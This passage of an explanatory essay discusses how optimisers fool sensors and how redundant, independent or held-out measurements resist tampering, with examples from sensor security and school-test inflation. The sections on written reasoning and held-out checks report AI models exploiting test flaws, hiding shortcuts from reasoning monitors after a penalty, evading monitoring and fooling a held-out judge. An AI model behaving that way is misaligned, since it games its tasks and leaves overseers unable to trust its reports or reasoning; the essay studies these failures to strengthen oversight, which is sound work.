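A detector may also learn the wrong distinction from the failures it is trained on. In one version of the stories, Roger and colleagues added a note stating whether the auditor's checks would be inconsistent or show evidence of tampering. The tampering probe then failed, apparently because it had learned to predict whether the auditor would find evidence rather than whether tampering took place, so it would have missed well-hidden tampering. Retraining the whole measurement-predicting model did about as badly as the probe. Training a whole model from scratch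 to predict evidence of tampering worked much better, with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95 in some trials.

A detector can make the opposite mistake when someone other than the security system tries to interfere with the sensors. Suppose a thief tries to fake an alarm and the system stops it. The detector might flag the case because it involves attempted tampering, even though the diamond is safe and the readings are correct. Penalising the system for such cases would discourage it from protecting the sensors.

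Looking inside the predictor with a probe doesn't require failed attempts, but it works only if the predictor represents the difference between real and fake success. A program that uses only the Fermat test does the same calculation for a prime and for a Carmichael number, and both pass. Nothing in that calculation distinguishes them, so the probe would have to learn a better test for primes by itself.

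Roger and colleagues did not test whether a system could learn to evade the detectors. If an owner rewards a system for a low tampering score, the detector becomes another sensor that the system can learn to fool.

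## When additional sensors still protect

An additional sensor can still protect the owner if the system can corrupt only a limited number of sensors, if faking success is harder than achieving it, or if the sensor isn't used in the selection.

### A limit on the number of corrupted sensors

Suppose an attacker can corrupt at most *f* sensors and make them report anything. If the owner has 2*f* + 1 sensors and the rest work correctly, a majority vote always gives the right answer, because at least *f* + 1 votes are correct. Five sensors are therefore enough to tolerate two corrupted ones. With four, the vote may split two against two, and the owner cannot tell which pair is right.

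For sensors that report numbers, the median does the same job. Suppose three thermometers correctly read 19.8, 20.0 and 20.1 degrees, and an attacker makes two others read 90. The average is 48 degrees, but the median is 20.1. As long as most of the thermometers are correct, the median stays within the range of the correct readings.

The guarantee is deterministic. It holds no matter how long a search runs or how strongly the errors are correlated, as long as no more than *f* sensors are wrong at once.

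An owner who worries only about false reports of success needs fewer sensors. If a result counts only when every sensor reports success, and at most *f* sensors are corrupted, *f* + 1 sensors are enough because at least one is still correct. But a single corrupted sensor can then keep every real success from counting. A saboteur might do that, but a system that gains only from reported success has no reason to.

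Ordinary faults also count towards the limit. Park, Ivanov and colleagues show this for vehicles in *Sensor Attack Detection in the Presence of Transient Faults* (2015). Each of *n* sensors gives a range that should contain the true value. The vehicle's software finds the values that lie in at least *n* − *f* of the ranges. If a sensor's range contains none of these values, the software treats that sensor as faulty or under attack.

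Suppose a wheel sensor puts a vehicle's speed at 9 to 11 metres per second, a motion sensor at 9.5 to 11.5, and GPS at 13 to 15. If at most one sensor is wrong, the speed must be between 9.5 and 11, and the GPS reading is false. But if an attacker also moves the motion sensor's range to 13.5 to 15.5, the same method gives a speed of 13.5 to 15 and labels the wheel sensor, the only correct one, faulty.

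GPS can also fail without an attack, for instance in a tunnel. A system with three sensors can't tolerate such a failure and an attack on another sensor at the same time. Park and colleagues therefore allow each sensor a few wrong readings in a given period and suspect it only when it exceeds that limit. They leave the problem of attacks that stay within the limit to later work.

### Recovering the state of a system

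A simple majority vote cannot settle the readings of sensors that measure different things. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out when a control centre can still recover a system's true state from such sensors, a problem called *secure state estimation*. In their linear model, which leaves out ordinary measurement noise, the state can be recovered despite an attack on any *s* sensors exactly when it stays *observable* after any 2*s* sensors are removed, meaning that the remaining readings are enough to determine it.

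The number is 2*s* rather than *s* because an attacker who can change *s* readings can make two states look identical if they differ on only 2*s* sensors. If the system is in the first state, the attacker changes *s* of the differing readings to what they would be in the second. If it is in the second state, the attacker changes the other *s* readings to what they would be in the first. The control centre receives the same readings in both cases, so no method can distinguish them. The attacker cannot do this if every pair of states differs on more than 2*s* sensors.

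In the earlier example of two factories that use 30 and 50 units of power, an attack on the first meter alone changes the three readings to 40, 50 and 80. The control centre can tell that the readings are inconsistent, but not which meter is wrong. The first or second meter could be 10 too high, or the third, which measures the total, could be 10 too low. This follows from the condition, because removing any two meters leaves only one, which cannot determine both factories' use.

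Whether a fourth meter helps depends on what it measures. A second meter for the total would rule out a fault in the first total meter, but would not show which factory's meter was wrong. The combined electricity bill would be more useful if the second factory paid twice as much per unit. The bill would be 30 + 2 × 50 = 130, and a fault in the first factory's meter would be the only single error that could explain readings of 40, 50, 80 and 130. Any two of these four readings determine both factories' use, so the system can withstand an attack on one of them.

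Readings taken over time can also supply missing information. If a train moves at constant speed, two successive readings from one position sensor give both its position and its speed. With three position sensors, both can therefore still be determined when an attacker corrupts one sensor. Replacing one of the three with a speedometer makes the set more varied but less secure. If an attacker shifts all of one position sensor's readings by 100 metres, the two position sensors disagree about where the train is but still imply the same speed, so the speedometer can't be used to tell which one is wrong.

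Fawzi and colleagues prove that no system can recover once an attacker controls half or more of its sensors, and that almost all systems in their model can recover if the attacker controls fewer. Real systems with a regular structure can do much worse. In the power-grid simulations by Liu, Ning and Reiter, changing 10 of the 1,122 meters was usually enough to imitate a change in one part of the grid's state. By the condition above, the control centre could then be sure of recovering from at most four altered meters.

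It can also be hard to find out how many attacks a particular system survives. The straightforward method is to remove sets of sensors and check whether the rest still determine the state, which can take about a million checks for 20 sensors.

### When one change corrupts every sensor

Fawzi and colleagues assume nothing about the attacker except how many sensors are under attack. They count interference with a sensor's communication link as an attack on that sensor. If every sensor uses the same link, one intervention on it corrupts them all. A system with five cameras can tolerate the corruption of any two, but a photograph placed in front of the display case corrupts all five.

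The owner should therefore apply the 2*f* + 1 rule to the number of separate paths, given by the vertex-cut count, instead of the number of sensors. When three cameras, a scale and a heat probe guard a diamond, a thief who controls the light controls three of the five votes and wins a simple majority. If the cameras share one vote, the thief controls only one of three, and the scale and the probe can outvote the cameras. This change requires no new equipment, but a fault in the scale or the probe now matters more.

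Even then, something has to keep the number of corrupted paths below the limit. In a factory, locked rooms and separate networks may do this. In a search over a computer program's possible actions, there may be no fixed limit on how many paths can be corrupted, though some fakes are harder to find than others.

### Making a fake more expensive than the outcome

An optimiser that selects only for measured success will tend to end up with the easiest way to produce it. An additional sensor therefore protects the owner if it makes even the easiest fake harder to produce than the real outcome.

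Suppose a contractor can insulate a roof for £10,000. The owner pays after seeing photographs, a heat survey and energy readings, which would cost the contractor £4,000, £5,000 and £6,000 to fake. If all three go into one online report, the contractor could instead pay someone £7,000 to alter it.

| Checks | Cheapest fake | Cost | Cheaper than insulating the roof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | fake the photographs | £4,000 | yes |
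| Photographs and heat survey | fake both | £9,000 | yes |
| All three, sent separately | fake all three | £15,000 | no |
| All three, in one report | alter the report | £7,000 | yes |
| The same, with an inspection added to the report | alter the report | £7,000 | yes |
| The same, with the inspector telling the owner directly | alter the report and bribe the inspector for £8,000 | £15,000 | no |

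The third check makes honest work cheaper than cheating, but the shared report makes cheating cheaper again. An inspection helps only if its result reaches the owner separately from that report. The owner could also make the report harder to alter. If altering it cost £12,000, three checks would be enough without an inspector.

The cost of faking the checks depends on the voting rule. If the owner accepts any two of the three separate checks, the contractor can fake the cheapest two for £9,000.

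With a majority vote, adding sensors can make the result cheaper to fake. Suppose each of three sensors costs £8,000 to fake, so faking a majority costs £16,000. If the owner adds two sensors that cost £1,000 each to fake, the contractor needs three votes out of five, but can fake both new sensors and one of the originals for £10,000. Park and colleagues warn of a similar problem in vehicles, where GPS is easy to deceive and a wheel sensor is difficult to reach. When every sensor must pass, adding one never lowers the cost of faking the result.

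Additional sensors protect against a search when fooling them all takes more attempts than achieving the real outcome. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 achieves the outcome. If it takes about a million attempts to find a fake that passes three independent sensors, the search will probably find the real outcome first. If the sensors share a flaw that lets through a fake once in every 2,000 actions, it will probably find the fake first. Sets of diverse program versions or reward models have both separate and shared weaknesses, which is consistent with the partial gains they provide.

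Faking is cheaper when the contractor can reuse the same methods. If £15,000 buys methods that work for two roofs, faking costs £7,500 per roof, which is less than doing the work. A system in training also reuses successful tricks, because it is rewarded for them. An owner can raise the cost of faking again by changing the checks between jobs in ways the contractor cannot predict.

### Measurements kept out of the optimisation

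A *held-out measurement* is one that played no part in the selection or training whose result it checks. If a search has to satisfy a sensor, every fake it returns will fool that sensor. But a held-out sensor that wrongly passes 1% of failures still catches 99% of the fakes, provided its errors are unrelated to those of the other sensors. The road tests that exposed Volkswagen's defeat device worked as held-out measurements because the software was not designed to pass them.

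School tests provide a larger example. In the 1990s, Kentucky rewarded or penalised its schools partly for their results on a state test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS). Samples of pupils also took a national test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which had no consequences for schools. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998), Koretz and Barron compared results on the two tests to examine whether large gains on the state test reflected better learning or inflated scores.

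From 1992 to 1994, Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test but fell slightly on the national one, according to Education Week (2008). Koretz told the newspaper that the two should have moved more or less together, and called the state gains "bogus". Teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) had likewise credited the initial gains in their schools much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills.

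Pupils may not have tried as hard on the national test because it did not matter to their schools. That could explain their lower scores on it, but not why scores on the two tests moved in different directions, unless effort also fell between 1992 and 1994. The state test may also have covered some skills that the national test did not, in which case part of the gain was real but limited to those skills.

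Kentucky was among the most serious cases researchers have found. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) cite an earlier comparison of 26 states from 2003 to 2005, in which results on state tests rose by an average of 0.08 standard deviations more than results on the national test. A gain of that size would move an average pupil only from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. Reardon and colleagues combine the two tests to estimate the real trend, treating neither as the ground truth.

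Researchers also disagree about why scores become inflated. *Source of Lake Wobegon* argues that there is little evidence that high stakes inflate scores through teaching to the test, and criticises other researchers for ruling out deliberate cheating by educators. A separate test can reveal the inflation whether educators gamed the first test by coaching pupils or tampered with it by changing answers, provided that they cannot also prepare pupils for the separate test or tamper with it.

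A test with consequences can keep some of its value if its questions change in ways that teachers cannot predict, so holding a test out completely may not be necessary. Koretz explained in Education Week that teachers need some knowledge of this year's test, such as its content, format or scoring, to prepare pupils in a way that inflates scores.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers monitor this text for signs of shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in a test instead of solving the problem. The text is useful evidence partly because training usually does not reward the model for making it look innocent.

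*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more results from the safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning. Over the same period, features typical of hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that hacking had become much rarer, when it had probably increased. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number that the model did not mention roughly quadrupled.

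In a comparable run where the penalty could not depend on the reasoning, such terms stayed about as frequent throughout, which makes the penalty a likely cause of the decline. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

Google avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, but it does use what they find to repair training environments that a model could exploit. Repairing an environment removes an opportunity to cheat, whereas penalising suspicious reasoning can teach the model to cheat without writing about it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Google's policy in *Gemini 4 Argon* and suggests that indirect pressure may still be making reasoning harder to monitor.

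Monitoring a model's written reasoning can also protect because evading it can hurt the model's performance. Mowshowitz reports that Gemini 4 Argon can often evade this kind of monitoring when it has a motive to, but then performs worse on hard tasks. On easier tasks, where the model needs less written reasoning, evasion may have little effect on performance.

### When a held-out measurement becomes a target

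A developer who holds a measurement out of training usually still wants to act on it. If a system fails this final check, the developer may discard it and train another, which makes the check part of the selection process.

Suppose 10% of training runs produce a system that works, and the other 90% produce one that only fools the sensors used in training. A held-out check passes every working system and catches 95% of the fakes. A developer who trains once has a 4.5% chance of accepting a fake. A developer who keeps training new systems until one passes gives the same check more chances to miss a fake. This takes about seven runs on average, and the accepted system is a fake 31% of the time.

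Choosing the highest-scoring of several systems overstates its ability less if the check's errors are random. Suppose ten systems would each answer 80% of all possible questions correctly, and a developer tests each of them on 1,000 questions. If their errors are independent, the highest score will overstate that system's ability by about 2 percentage points on average. With a hundred systems, the overstatement rises to about 3 points. It is larger when the check has a flaw that some systems can exploit, and larger still when the developer changes a system in response to each failure.

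Few studies have directly measured how quickly a held-out check loses its value. In Kentucky, a large gap appeared within two years, but that test had consequences from the start. Results on other new state tests also rose quickly. In Washington state, the share of fourth graders who met the mathematics standard rose from 21.4% in 1997 to 37.3% in 1999 (Education Week, 2000), although those figures do not separate learning from score inflation.

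*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, a 1991 study by Koretz and others, followed a large, poor urban district over four years. Pupils did much worse on unfamiliar tests of the same content than on the district's usual ones. *Source of Lake Wobegon* criticises the study for not identifying the district or the tests.

AI training can be much faster. In the earlier experiment, the small model began to fool the held-out judge, gpt-oss-120b, within about 1,000 training steps. However, the judge used in training had imitated gpt-oss-120b, so the two judges' errors were not independent.

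A developer who needs to use one held-out check repeatedly can save another for a single use at the end. In the example with repeated training runs, a second check that also catches 95% of fakes, and whose errors are unrelated to the first's, would reduce the chance of accepting a fake from 31% to about 1.6%. If the system fails this final check and the developer trains another, the new system will need a new final check.
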